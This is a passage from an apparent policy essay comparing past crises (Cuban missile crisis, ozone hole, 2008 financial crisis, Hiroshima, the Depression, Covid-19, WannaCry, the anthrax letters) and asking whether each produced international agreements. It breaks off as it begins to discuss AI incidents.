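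In August 1962, two months before the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and Britain proposed a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect with its own instruments, without inspections. The Soviet Union refused. After the crisis the two sides returned to negotiating a full ban and came closer to agreement than before, but Khrushchev offered only two or three inspections a year and the Americans would not accept fewer than seven. In July 1963 he accepted a partial ban much like the one Moscow had rejected a year earlier, and the three governments signed it on 5 August.

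The missile crisis is one explanation for this change of mind. It had frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev, and they wrote to each other afterwards about reducing the danger. But Khrushchev's quarrel with China had also become open, which gave him a reason to improve relations with the West, and both superpowers had just finished large series of tests. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, in *A Constructed Peace* (1999), places the treaty within a wider settlement over Germany, in which Moscow mainly wanted to keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands. The crisis probably brought the agreement forward, but negotiators had already spent five years working out what the two sides could accept.

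The treaty is binding but has no inspections, so it belongs to the third grade. It ended atmospheric testing by the three countries that signed it first, and radioactive fallout declined sharply. France and China did not join, and they kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The treaty did little to slow weapons development because the superpowers moved their tests underground, and each carried out more tests after signing than before.

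The arms race continued. By common estimates, the Soviet Union had a little over 3,000 nuclear warheads in 1962 and about 40,000 in 1986. Vasily Kuznetsov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, reportedly told an American negotiator soon after the crisis that the United States would never be able to do this to his country again. Soviet planners had begun some of the new missile programmes before 1962, so the crisis was not the only cause of the build-up, but it convinced many in Moscow that they had been forced to retreat because they were weaker. The same fear therefore led the superpowers to accept limits that required little sacrifice, while they kept racing where their leaders thought security depended on it. They did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972.

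Some accounts also credit the crisis with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the only agreement among these cases that clearly reaches the fourth grade. States without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept inspections by the IAEA. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that the agency cannot punish violations itself but can report them to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The five states that had tested a weapon before 1967 could keep theirs and promised only to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

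Ireland had proposed such a treaty in 1958, and the UN General Assembly had unanimously endorsed the idea in 1961. The superpowers finished it in 1968. By then, China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, had given them a more recent reason than the missile crisis to worry about which country would get nuclear weapons next. Both also benefited from a treaty that mainly restricted other countries. The missile crisis had a more direct influence in Latin America, where governments had seen how easily a neighbour's missiles could put them in danger. In 1967 they signed the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from the region and also relies on the IAEA's inspectors.

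### The hole in the ozone layer

In May 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin, reported in *Nature* that October ozone levels above their station had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s. Ozone in the upper atmosphere blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which limits the chemicals that destroy ozone. The protocol is the most successful of the agreements in this section, but it is also the hardest to attribute to a crisis.

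Scientists had known about the danger since 1974, when Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone there. The United States banned them from most spray cans in 1978. In March 1985, two months before the British paper appeared, 20 countries and the European Community signed the Vienna Convention, a promise to cooperate on research into the problem. The convention didn't limit CFCs, but delegates at the same meeting agreed to start work on a protocol that might, so the timetable for Montreal was set before the public knew about the hole.

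Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator of the Montreal Protocol, wrote in his memoir *Ozone Diplomacy* that the Antarctic ozone hole had little influence on the talks. Scientific models had not predicted the hole, nobody had proved what caused it, and delegates deliberately based their arguments on the older theory of a gradual global loss of ozone. The strongest evidence linking the hole to CFCs came from research flights over Antarctica in August and September 1987, and the scientists presented their findings two weeks after the protocol was signed.

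The political scientist Karen Litfin disagrees, arguing in *Ozone Discourses* (1994) that the ozone hole made people readier to accept precautions before the science was certain, even though officials left it out of their papers. Her theory is plausible, because negotiators read newspapers and satellite images of the hole had appeared around the world. But it is hard to test, since an influence that nobody mentioned leaves few records. American officials had also justified their opening demand for cuts of up to 95% with estimates of future skin cancers, which they could have calculated without knowing about the hole.

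Those estimates gave the United States an unusually strong reason to act. According to the economist Scott Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the US Environmental Protection Agency put the country's benefits from the protocol at nearly $3.6 trillion, mostly from deaths avoided, and its costs at $21 billion. Even if no other country had cut its CFCs, the United States would have gained almost $1.4 trillion by cutting its own. Cutting was therefore its best choice whatever others did, so it faced neither a prisoner's dilemma nor an assurance game. Its main task was to persuade countries that had less to gain.

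Industry had resisted limits for years. DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had cut back its search for substitutes around 1980, when new rules began to look unlikely. In 1986 it said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation made them worth selling. American producers also backed an international limit that year, because they feared the United States would otherwise restrict only them and leave the market to European competitors. Substitutes made the agreement easier, but companies developed them because they expected regulation.

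The Montreal Protocol froze the use of the main CFCs at 1986 levels from 1989, and required countries to halve it by 1998. To win over reluctant states, negotiators let the Soviet Union finish the factories already in its five-year plan and gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. Members also agreed to restrict trade in CFCs with countries outside the agreement, which put pressure on them to join and kept factories from escaping the rules by moving abroad. China and India stayed out at first, but joined in 1991 and 1992, after richer countries had agreed in 1990 to create a fund to help poorer ones pay for the switch away from CFCs.

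The ozone hole influenced governments more after they signed the Montreal Protocol than before. They had reached the agreement in response to a gradual threat, and then strengthened it because of frightening new evidence. In March 1988 an international panel of scientists confirmed that CFCs were the main cause of the hole and that ozone was also thinning over the northern hemisphere. Within days, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. In 1990 governments replaced the protocol's 50% cut with a full phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 richer countries brought their deadline forward to 1996. Governments could act quickly because the protocol lets members tighten existing limits without ratifying a new treaty.

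Countries report their own production, and a committee examines those that miss their targets. The agreement was third-grade when it was signed but has since moved close to the fourth grade. Cheating is also hard to hide because CFCs mix into the air, where instruments can detect them. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas had risen unexpectedly, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese government cracked down. No comparable instrument can detect from a distance what is being trained in a data centre.

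### The financial crisis of 2007–08

The American investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed on 15 September 2008, after a year of mounting losses on risky mortgages. Within days, banks in many countries stopped lending to one another. On 8 October the Federal Reserve and five other central banks cut interest rates together. In November the leaders of the G20, a group of 19 large economies and the European Union, held their first summit in Washington. At their second, in London in April 2009, they announced $1.1 trillion in support for the world economy, most of it through the International Monetary Fund.

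The leaders also created the Financial Stability Board, in which finance ministries, central banks and regulators look for dangers in the financial system and set common standards. In December 2010 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central bankers and regulators, published the Basel III standards. The most important of these concern capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses before its depositors lose anything. Under the old rules, a bank could hold high-quality capital worth as little as 2% of its risk-weighted assets. Basel III raised the minimum to 4.5% and added a buffer of 2.5%. The Financial Stability Board began to publish a list of the world's most important banks, which must hold even more capital.

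None of these agreements is a treaty. The board's charter creates no legal rights or obligations, and Basel III takes effect in a country only when that country writes it into its own law. On the scale of coordination, the response was a joint declaration followed by parallel national action. But it includes more checking of compliance than many treaties do. Since 2012, teams from the Basel Committee have compared each member's rules with the common standard and published the results. In 2014 they found the European Union "materially non-compliant". The EU faced no penalty and kept several of the exceptions the teams had criticised.

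Almost every institution involved existed before the crisis. Central banks had set up the Basel Committee in 1974 after a German bank failed, and Basel III was its third set of capital standards. The G20 had met since 1999 as a group of finance ministers, and the Financial Stability Board replaced a smaller forum founded that same year. Wilkinson and colleagues consider these existing institutions one of the main reasons for the quick response. They add that all the major economies suffered at the same time, that regulators understood how the panic was spreading, and that emergency powers let officials act without the usual delays.

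The 2008 financial crisis harmed China less than the United States. No large Chinese bank failed, and China's economy grew by about 9% in both 2008 and 2009. But Chinese exports fell sharply, and the Chinese government held hundreds of billions of dollars in American government debt and mortgage-backed bonds, so it had reasons to want the United States to recover. China also gained status from the G20, which gave it a seat among the countries that steered the world economy. In 2009 it joined the Basel Committee, whose banking standards it had previously followed but not helped write.

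Scholars disagree about how much the leaders' agreements achieved. Daniel Drezner, in *The System Worked* (2014), argues that international institutions helped prevent a second Great Depression. Eric Helleiner, in *The Status Quo Crisis* (2014), gives much of the credit to the Federal Reserve, which lent dollars to 14 foreign central banks, at one point more than $580 billion, so that they could rescue banks in their own countries. The Fed did this without a summit, to protect the American economy by protecting others. In November 2008 the G20 leaders pledged not to raise new trade barriers for a year, but by March 2009 the World Bank had found that 17 of the 20 members had introduced measures that restricted trade. Still, governments avoided tariff wars like those of the 1930s.

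The crisis clearly caused Basel III, in the sense that nobody planned such a large increase in capital before 2008. It also determined who wrote the rules. The G20 covered most of the world's banking, and a small group can agree faster, but more than 170 countries, including most of the poorest, had no seat. Wilkinson and colleagues note that many states hurt by the crisis had little say in the remedies, and so had new rules imposed on them. The UN held its own conference on the crisis in June 2009, open to all its members, but the large economies had already made their main decisions in London.

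Governments have since loosened some of the rules. In 2018 the United States Congress raised the asset threshold above which banks automatically face the strictest supervision, from $50 billion to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, failed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve concluded in a review that weaker regulation was one of the reasons. That July, American regulators proposed raising the capital of large banks by about 16% to complete Basel III. Banks campaigned against the plan, and the following year the regulators cut the proposed increase to 9% but did not adopt it. Britain and the European Union then postponed parts of their own rules until 2027, partly so that their banks would not be at a disadvantage. In November 2025 American regulators lowered an extra capital requirement for the largest banks.

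The agreement on bank capital looks like an assurance game. Each government is willing to restrain its banks if the others do, but becomes less willing when a major competitor hesitates. The agreement has weakened, but most of the increase in capital has survived so far. Because there is no treaty, a government that relaxes its rules has no legal duty to explain itself to the others.

### Limits and duties to share information

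The grades measure only the form of an agreement, so the table also lists what each one limited.

| Agreement | Grade | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline memorandum, 1963 | 3 | Nothing. The two sides keep a line open |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | 3 | Nuclear tests anywhere except underground |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 4 | The spread of nuclear weapons to states that had none |
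| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 3, later close to 4 | The production and use of CFCs |
| Early Notification Convention, 1986 | 3 | Nothing. States report accidents that endanger others |
| Assistance Convention, 1986 | 3 | Nothing. States answer requests for help |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety, 1994 | 3 | Unsafe plants, though each state judges its own |
| Basel III, 2010 | 2, carried out through 1 | How little capital banks may hold, where national law adopts it |

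The agreements that came fastest, the hotline and the two conventions of 1986, only obliged governments to communicate. That is still useful, since a few hours' warning of radioactive fallout lets a government keep children indoors. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists 136 parties to the notification convention. But states did not have to give up anything they wanted except secrecy, and the notification convention let them keep some of that.

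The agreements that imposed limits mostly spared what the leading powers cared about. The Non-Proliferation Treaty restricted countries such as Sweden, which had worked on a bomb, but left the American and Soviet arsenals alone. The Montreal Protocol hurt some chemical companies, but they expected to have substitutes, and the United States expected to gain far more than it lost. Basel III restrained banks that governments had just had to rescue, and the governments kept the right to change the rules later. None of the four crises led, within a few years, to a binding limit on something that both main rivals still considered vital to their security. The test ban came closest, but it let both superpowers keep improving their weapons through underground tests.

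## Crises that were followed by little cooperation or by more rivalry

Five other crises alarmed governments, and each time someone proposed a plan for countries to act together. Most of the plans failed or remain unfinished, and some of the crises made rivals compete harder. A fair comparison with Chernobyl or the ozone hole requires knowing, for each case, what people proposed, who refused and why, and what governments finally agreed.

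### Hiroshima and the Baruch Plan

The United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with atomic bombs on 6 and 9 August 1945. Estimates of deaths by the end of that year range from about 110,000 to 210,000. Many people expected the next major war to destroy cities everywhere, and top American officials were discussing ideas that would have sounded naive a year earlier. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes this period as a rare moment when influential people in the only country with the bomb seriously considered giving it up. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and the General Assembly set it up a month later.

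A State Department committee produced the most detailed American plan in March 1946. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, led the committee, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer led the consultants who wrote the plan. The consultants thought inspection alone would fail because the same plant can make fuel for power stations and material for bombs, so inspectors would have to work out what its owners intended. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own every uranium mine and every plant that could supply a weapons programme. Any national uranium mine would then be a violation, whatever its purpose. The authority would spread its plants across several countries so that no country would start far ahead if the system broke down and governments seized the plants on their soil.

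President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American position. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson–Lilienthal report and changed it in several ways before presenting his own plan on 14 June 1946. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered with a counterproposal five days later.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's proposal |
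|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the dangerous work | An international authority, which also does all the mining | An international authority, but private firms may mine and refine | Each state, under a ban on atomic weapons |
| How others check | The authority owns the dangerous plants and inspects the rest | The same, after a first survey of each country's uranium | A committee under the UN Security Council |
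| Punishment | Left open | Swift and certain, with no veto | Each state's own courts, and the veto stays |
| When the United States gives up its bombs | At the end of a series of steps | At the end of a series of steps | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |

Baruch spent much of his effort arguing that the veto, which lets any permanent member of the Security Council block a decision, should not apply to violations of the treaty. Several Americans, including Acheson, thought this was pointless because the only serious punishment for a great power that broke the treaty would be war, and the other powers could go to war whatever happened in the Security Council. But the United States and its allies dominated the council, so without a veto the Soviet Union could expect to lose any vote on whether it had cheated.

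In June the American ambassador in Moscow, Walter Bedell Smith, told Washington that Gromyko's proposal was "thoroughly disingenuous" and hid the basic issue, which was inspection. By autumn the Soviet leaders saw that this criticism was hurting them. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables in which the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, told Stalin that the Americans were attacking the Soviet position for its silence on international control. Molotov suggested calling for permanent control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin approved this on 9 November. Stalin's sincerity is doubtful. Zaidi and Dafoe report that he opposed foreign missions on Soviet soil, and calling for inspectors at the UN committed him to nothing until there was a treaty.

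The commission voted on Baruch's proposals at the end of December, with ten members in favor and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet abstention was enough to stop the plan, because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. According to OSTI's *international control*, a history by the US Department of Energy, the Soviet Union objected that the plan did not prohibit the bomb. The American government was sending its soldiers home while Soviet troops stayed in Europe, and it would not give up its atomic weapons without adequate controls.

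### Who gives up what first

Even if both governments had wanted international control, they would have had to agree on the order of steps. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have revealed its uranium resources at the start, while the United States kept its bombs until the end. If the process had collapsed halfway, the United States would have learned which Soviet sites to target and given up almost nothing. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs within three months, with little assurance that the Soviet Union was not secretly building its own.

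A small example shows why this can prevent an agreement that both sides want. Suppose a completed agreement is worth 4 to each side, and both think there is a 30% chance that the process will collapse after the first side has made its concession but before the second has. The first side would then lose 10. The side that goes first can expect 70% of 4 minus 30% of 10, which is −0.2, while the side that goes second can expect 70% of 4, or 2.8. Each government will therefore agree only to go second. This can happen even if neither plans to cheat, because a new president or a hostile Senate could also make the process collapse.

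The usual remedy is to divide the concessions into smaller pieces and take turns. If neither side is ever more than half a concession ahead, the most either can lose is 5. Going first is worth at least 1.3 (70% of 4 minus 30% of 5), so both sides accept.

Dividing the concessions was difficult in 1946 because much of what the two sides had to trade was knowledge. Neither side could take back what it revealed, whether that was the location of a Soviet uranium mine or an American explanation of how to build a bomb. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, argued that the Soviets had only two cards to play, American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviets to give up both at once, while the United States kept its bombs, factories and air bases. *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, asked why the Americans could go on making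 bombs during most of the process. Gromyko's proposed sequence seems less lopsided given that the Americans would still have known how to rebuild their bombs, but it would have left them without any for a time, and with a much smaller army than the Soviet Union's.

An earlier American proposal, made by the State Department in December 1945, was more flexible and would have let work on one stage begin before the previous stage was complete. Secretary of State James Byrnes left key passages on the stages out of the version he presented in Moscow. Truman was upset, and Byrnes had to put them back. A government that gives up a powerful weapon has to persuade its rival and also its own legislature and public, who usually want the other side to go first.

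Even a well-chosen order of steps might have failed, because inspections that reveal enough to reassure one side can also expose the other to attack. American planners wanted to know how far the Soviet programme had got, and Soviet leaders feared that anyone with that information could bomb it. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring scheme that would have given the Americans enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's survival.

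### Whether agreement was ever possible

Historians disagree about whether a better offer could have worked. Zaidi and Dafoe, who draw mainly on other historians' research, call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough. They think clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have saved the plan, and that success would have required very different circumstances, such as two powers of equal strength, or Stalin's death in autumn 1945 and a more accommodating successor.

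Much of the case for this view rests on evidence about Stalin. He ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, months before anyone showed him an American plan. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. That is a late recollection, but Stalin's programme never slowed during the negotiations. The Carnegie Endowment adds that he would not accept limits on Soviet sovereignty that might have locked in an American lead, even briefly.

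The Americans were not much more willing. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the United States should keep the weapon until the world had effectively abolished war. Many officials expected the American monopoly to last for years. In 1948 Groves compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb the following year. Leaders who thought they would stay ahead had little reason to make a risky bargain, and their overconfidence made the arms race seem less dangerous than it was.

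Barton Bernstein, in *The Quest for Security* (1974), blames both the American and Soviet governments because neither would take the risks the other required. Martin Sherwin, in *A World Destroyed* (1975), emphasizes an earlier decision. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell Stalin about the bomb before it was finished and to begin talks on controlling it, but they refused. Soviet spies had already told Stalin about the project, so the secrecy probably did more to show him that his allies distrusted him than to keep him from building a bomb.

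Washington never offered an agreement that exposed both sides equally, so nobody knows how Stalin would have answered one, but the evidence about his intentions suggests he would probably have refused. That evidence is a weaker guide to other leaders, because Stalin seems to have feared the bomb less than most of them did and thought he could catch up.

After the negotiations failed, the world's stock of atomic weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. Fear of the bomb also led some people to recommend war. Several American generals wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had atomic weapons. In *If Russia Strikes* (1949), the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum to make Moscow accept the Baruch Plan, and with it the international control that scientists had campaigned for. If Moscow refused, the United States would use atomic bombs on Soviet nuclear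 facilities.

Parts of the Baruch Plan later returned in a weaker form. The IAEA, founded in 1957, inspects nuclear plants but does not own them. Los Alamos National Laboratory, where scientists designed the first bombs, counts today's nuclear safeguards as part of the plan's legacy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports an argument that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 succeeded where the Baruch Plan failed because by then each superpower could destroy the other. If that is right, the shock of Hiroshima was poorly suited to producing an agreement because it caused widespread fear but left the United States far ahead.

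### The Great Depression and the London conference of 1933

The Depression hurt nearly every large economy, which by itself should have made agreement easier, but governments first responded with a trade war. In June 1930, eight months after the Wall Street crash, the United States raised tariffs through the Smoot–Hawley Act, although more than a thousand American economists had asked President Hoover to veto it. Canada, France, Italy, Spain and Switzerland were among the countries that retaliated. In *The Smoot-Hawley Trade War* (2022), Kris Mitchener, Kevin O'Rourke and Kirsten Wandschneider estimate that American exports to retaliating countries fell by about 30%. Britain, long the main defender of free trade, adopted a general tariff in 1932.

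The League of Nations then called a conference on the crisis, and delegates from 66 countries met in London on 12 June 1933. They hoped to stabilise exchange rates and reduce tariffs. The United States had insisted on keeping war debts off the agenda, though the debts had badly strained its relations with Britain and France. France and the other countries whose currencies were still tied to gold wanted stable exchange rates before they would discuss trade. They feared that a partner could agree to lower its tariffs and then let its currency fall, which would make its exports cheaper and cancel the benefit of the tariff cut.

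President Roosevelt had taken the dollar off gold in April, and American prices had begun to recover. In a message published on 3 July, he rejected even a temporary deal on currencies and criticised the "old fetishes of so-called international bankers". The conference broke up three weeks later. It produced an agreement on silver among eight countries and led to a wheat export agreement that soon collapsed.

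Roosevelt had a good reason to refuse the deal, though people often cite the conference as a disaster of selfishness. Barry Eichengreen and Jeffrey Sachs showed in 1985 that countries that left gold early generally recovered sooner, so the deal might have prolonged the Depression in the United States. Governments can coordinate on a mistaken policy, and many of the experts in London were recommending one.

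The gold standard also helps to explain why governments avoided a similar trade war after 2008. A government defending a fixed exchange rate could not easily cut interest rates or let its currency fall, so tariffs were among the few tools it had left. In 2010 Eichengreen and Douglas Irwin found that countries that stayed on gold in the 1930s restricted trade more than those that left. By 2008 most large economies could cut interest rates and spend more, so they had less need to restrict trade.

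Cooperation resumed in smaller groups. A 1934 law let the American president negotiate tariff cuts with one country at a time, and in 1936 the United States, Britain and France issued parallel declarations on their currencies. Countries reached a broad trade agreement only in 1947, after the Second World War.

### Covid-19

Covid-19 threatened every country, and none could hope to keep it out for long. The official death toll is more than 7 million. Wilkinson and colleagues cite an estimate of between 19.2 and 36.3 million excess deaths, meaning deaths beyond the number expected from earlier years. Scientists cooperated quickly. Chinese researchers published the virus's genome in early January 2020, which helped others develop vaccines within a year.

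Governments did worse at cooperating, partly because they were arguing about whom to blame. President Trump called Covid-19 the "Chinese virus", and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that American soldiers had brought it to Wuhan. After Australia called for an independent inquiry into the origins, China put heavy tariffs on Australian barley and wine. The UN Security Council did not pass a resolution on the pandemic until July 2020, largely because the United States and China disagreed over whether to mention the World Health Organization (WHO). WHO experts visited Wuhan in early 2021, but China rejected the plan for a second phase of the investigation. The origin is still disputed because China has not released all the data that investigators asked for.

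Countries then competed for vaccines. Rich countries bought enough doses to vaccinate their populations several times over. The EU let member states block exports, and in spring 2021 India, the main supplier to the international vaccine scheme COVAX, stopped most of its exports to vaccinate its own people. COVAX had hoped to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but reached its first billion only in January 2022. Leaders protected their own populations first, as voters expected, but by late 2021 some countries were giving third doses to healthy adults while many health workers in Africa had not had their first.

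The United States also left the World Health Organization (WHO), which was supposed to coordinate the response. Trump accused the WHO of favouring China and gave notice of withdrawal in 2020. Joe Biden cancelled the withdrawal on his first day in office, and Trump ordered it again on the first day of his second term, in January 2025. It took effect a year later.

Governments did agree on some reforms. In 2024 the WHO's members amended the binding International Health Regulations to create a higher alert level called a "pandemic emergency". The amendments took effect in September 2025 for most countries, though the United States rejected them. On 20 May 2025 the members adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which the WHO describes as legally binding and the first of its kind. In the committee vote, 124 countries supported it, none opposed and 11 abstained.

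The Pandemic Agreement was still not in force in late 2026, and no country had ratified it. Countries cannot sign it until they have adopted an annex on sharing pathogens, and it then needs 60 ratifications. Negotiators had postponed the hardest question to get the agreement adopted, which is what countries get in return for sharing samples and genetic data from a dangerous new pathogen. According to NPR's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026), wealthy countries have agreed that 20% of the vaccines made in a pandemic emergency should go to the WHO. They object to making researchers accept conditions before using the data, because they think this would slow research when speed matters most.

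This is another dispute about who goes first. A country that sends a virus sample today gives up its bargaining power, while the promised vaccines may arrive a year later or not at all. Poorer countries therefore want companies to sign contracts before getting access. Sangeeta Shashikant of the Third World Network, a campaign group, told NPR that a company could "just say no" if the WHO asked for a contract five years later. James Love of Knowledge Ecology International, another non-profit, suggests a compromise in which anyone could use the data, but a company would have to sign a contract before selling the resulting product in a participating country. That would leave poorer countries with some bargaining power after sharing the data, though mainly over companies that want to sell in participating countries.

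Indonesia has already shown that withholding samples can work. In 2007 it stopped sharing bird flu samples because it expected to be unable to afford the vaccines that companies would make from them. Four years later the WHO's members adopted a system for influenza under which companies that use the samples promise vaccines or other benefits in return. Withholding the samples also delayed research on a virus that was killing people.

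Negotiators missed their first deadline for the annex, and on 22 May 2026 the World Health Assembly gave them another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares two proposals from that summer, one by a group of African countries and one by the European Union. Both include binding contracts and a WHO-coordinated laboratory network. They differ on where to keep samples and data, who may use them and on what terms, and when a company's obligations begin. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that nearly all the regional groups that spoke at the opening of the September talks raised the subject of contracts. That round ended without consensus, though *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes a calm atmosphere and some convergence.

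After two more weeks of talks in November, Brazil's ambassador reported considerable progress on access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). The countries still had no final text, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. If they meet it, countries will be able to start signing more than seven years after the WHO declared the emergency. The United States will probably not sign, since it has left the talks and is making separate deals in which countries give it pathogen data in return for health aid. These deals could weaken the shared system, because a country that has already traded its data to the United States has less to offer other countries.

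### WannaCry

On 12 May 2017 a program called WannaCry began encrypting files on computers around the world and demanding payment in bitcoin. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost the world about $8 billion. It affected more than a third of the trusts that run England's public hospitals, which had to cancel operations and divert ambulances. The attack cost the health service £92 million. A security researcher stopped the spread on the evening of 12 May by registering a web address that the program was built to check.

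Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw two months before WannaCry, but many organisations had not installed it. The American National Security Agency had found the flaw and kept it secret for spying, until an unknown group stole and published the agency's tool for exploiting it. In February 2017, before the attack, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had proposed a "Digital Geneva Convention", under which governments would promise not to attack civilian infrastructure and would report software flaws to the makers instead of hoarding them. WannaCry illustrated his argument well, but no major power took up the proposal. The United States published its own rules for deciding which flaws to disclose, and kept the right to hold some back.

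In December 2017 the United States, Britain and several allies publicly blamed North Korea for the WannaCry cyberattack. North Korea denied involvement, but few outside experts dispute the attribution. The American government later charged a North Korean programmer, who has never faced trial. The accusation had no result in international law because North Korea was already under heavy sanctions for its nuclear weapons, and its accusers did not want a treaty that would limit their own hacking.

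Diplomacy on cyberattacks got worse for a time. Six weeks after WannaCry, a group of experts from 25 governments, meeting at the UN, failed to agree on how international law applies to cyberattacks, including when a victim may retaliate. Days later, despite the warning from WannaCry, a Russian attack called NotPetya used the same stolen tool and caused even more damage. It began in Ukraine and spread to companies around the world.

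Wilkinson and colleagues say there was no international response because no institution had the authority or a prepared plan to act. They contrast this with the stronger response within Britain, where a new National Cyber Security Centre had the technical credibility to take charge. They also think the attack helped clarify that hospitals and other vital services are off limits. This is plausible, but in 2015 UN members had already endorsed a voluntary norm against damaging critical infrastructure. When they reaffirmed the norms in 2021 and singled out health care, they had Covid-19 in mind at least as much as the attack. The national reforms were easier because updating a hospital's computers makes it safer whether or not other countries update theirs.

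### The anthrax letters

The anthrax attacks of 2001 are a good test of whether a crisis can rescue an agreement that is almost ready. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no system for checking whether countries comply. Diplomats began negotiating a verification protocol in 1995 and had a complete draft by 2001. It would have required countries to declare certain laboratories and factories and to accept visits from inspectors. The United States rejected it on 25 July 2001, before the attacks.

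The American delegation argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would expose secrets. A laboratory that makes vaccines uses much of the same equipment as one that makes weapons, and a small weapons programme is easy to hide. Inspectors might also learn drug companies' commercial secrets, or find out which diseases the American biodefence programme could not yet protect against. Most other countries thought a weak system was better than none, but they saw little use in a protocol without the United States.

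Eight weeks later someone began posting letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and then to two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The letters closed congressional offices and came just after the attacks of 11 September, so Americans were about as frightened of biological weapons as they had ever been. But this fear did not revive the protocol. On the last day of a conference in December 2001, the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the delegates suspended the meeting for a year. When they returned, they agreed only to hold annual discussions.

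The letters did not resolve either American objection. The American government had never denied the danger of biological weapons, which supporters of the protocol could say the attacks proved. It doubted that inspections would find the weapons, and an anonymous person with a small amount of powder gave it no reason to think they would. The attacks also made it a higher priority to do biodefence research and to keep its secrets from inspectors. American spending on biodefence rose from less than $1 billion a year to several billion.

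The investigation made the protocol look even less relevant. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory, who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker worked legally in a laboratory the protocol would have allowed, and occasional visits by foreign inspectors would probably not have stopped him.

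Governments aimed their remedies at individuals and terrorists. The United States tightened its rules on who may handle dangerous pathogens. In April 2004 the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1540, which requires every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. The resolution is binding, but the attacks of 11 September and a Pakistani nuclear smuggling network prompted it more than the letters did. It also placed no obligations on the major powers' own biodefence programmes.

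### Hypotheses from the failures

Because cooperation largely failed in all five cases, features they share may be just as common among the successes. They suggest some hypotheses that other crises could test:

1. A crisis is less likely to lead to restraint if it reveals a new advantage as well as a new danger. The bomb did this in 1945, and the stolen hacking tool did it on a smaller scale in 2017. The Depression offered no such prize and the London conference still failed, so the absence of an advantage is not enough for agreement.
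2. Governments refuse agreements in which they must first hand over something they cannot take back. This fits the Soviet uranium sites and the virus samples. It would look weaker if poorer countries accepted an annex in 2027 that gave them no guarantees before they shared their data.
3. Governments prefer a remedy they can carry out alone, even when a joint one would work better. They left gold, bought vaccines, updated computers and expanded biodefence. The Montreal Protocol counts against this, because the United States expected to gain even by cutting CFCs alone and still pushed for a joint limit.
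4. Identifying the culprit does little for cooperation unless the accusers are also willing to limit themselves. The dispute over Covid-19's origins made cooperation harder, but a widely accepted attribution after WannaCry did not produce a treaty either.
5. A crisis rarely revives a proposal that a major power has rejected for reasons the crisis does not address. The anthrax letters fit this closely. The test ban is a partial counterexample, since Khrushchev accepted in 1963 much the same terms that he had refused before the missile crisis, but his quarrel with China had changed his interests in the meantime.

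## The conditions under which an AI incident could bring states together

Features that the failed cases share matter only if the successful ones lack them. Wilkinson and colleagues have the most developed list of such features, which they drew from interviews and three crises: the financial crisis of 2007–08, WannaCry and Covid-19. They argue that four factors decide how far a crisis changes governance:

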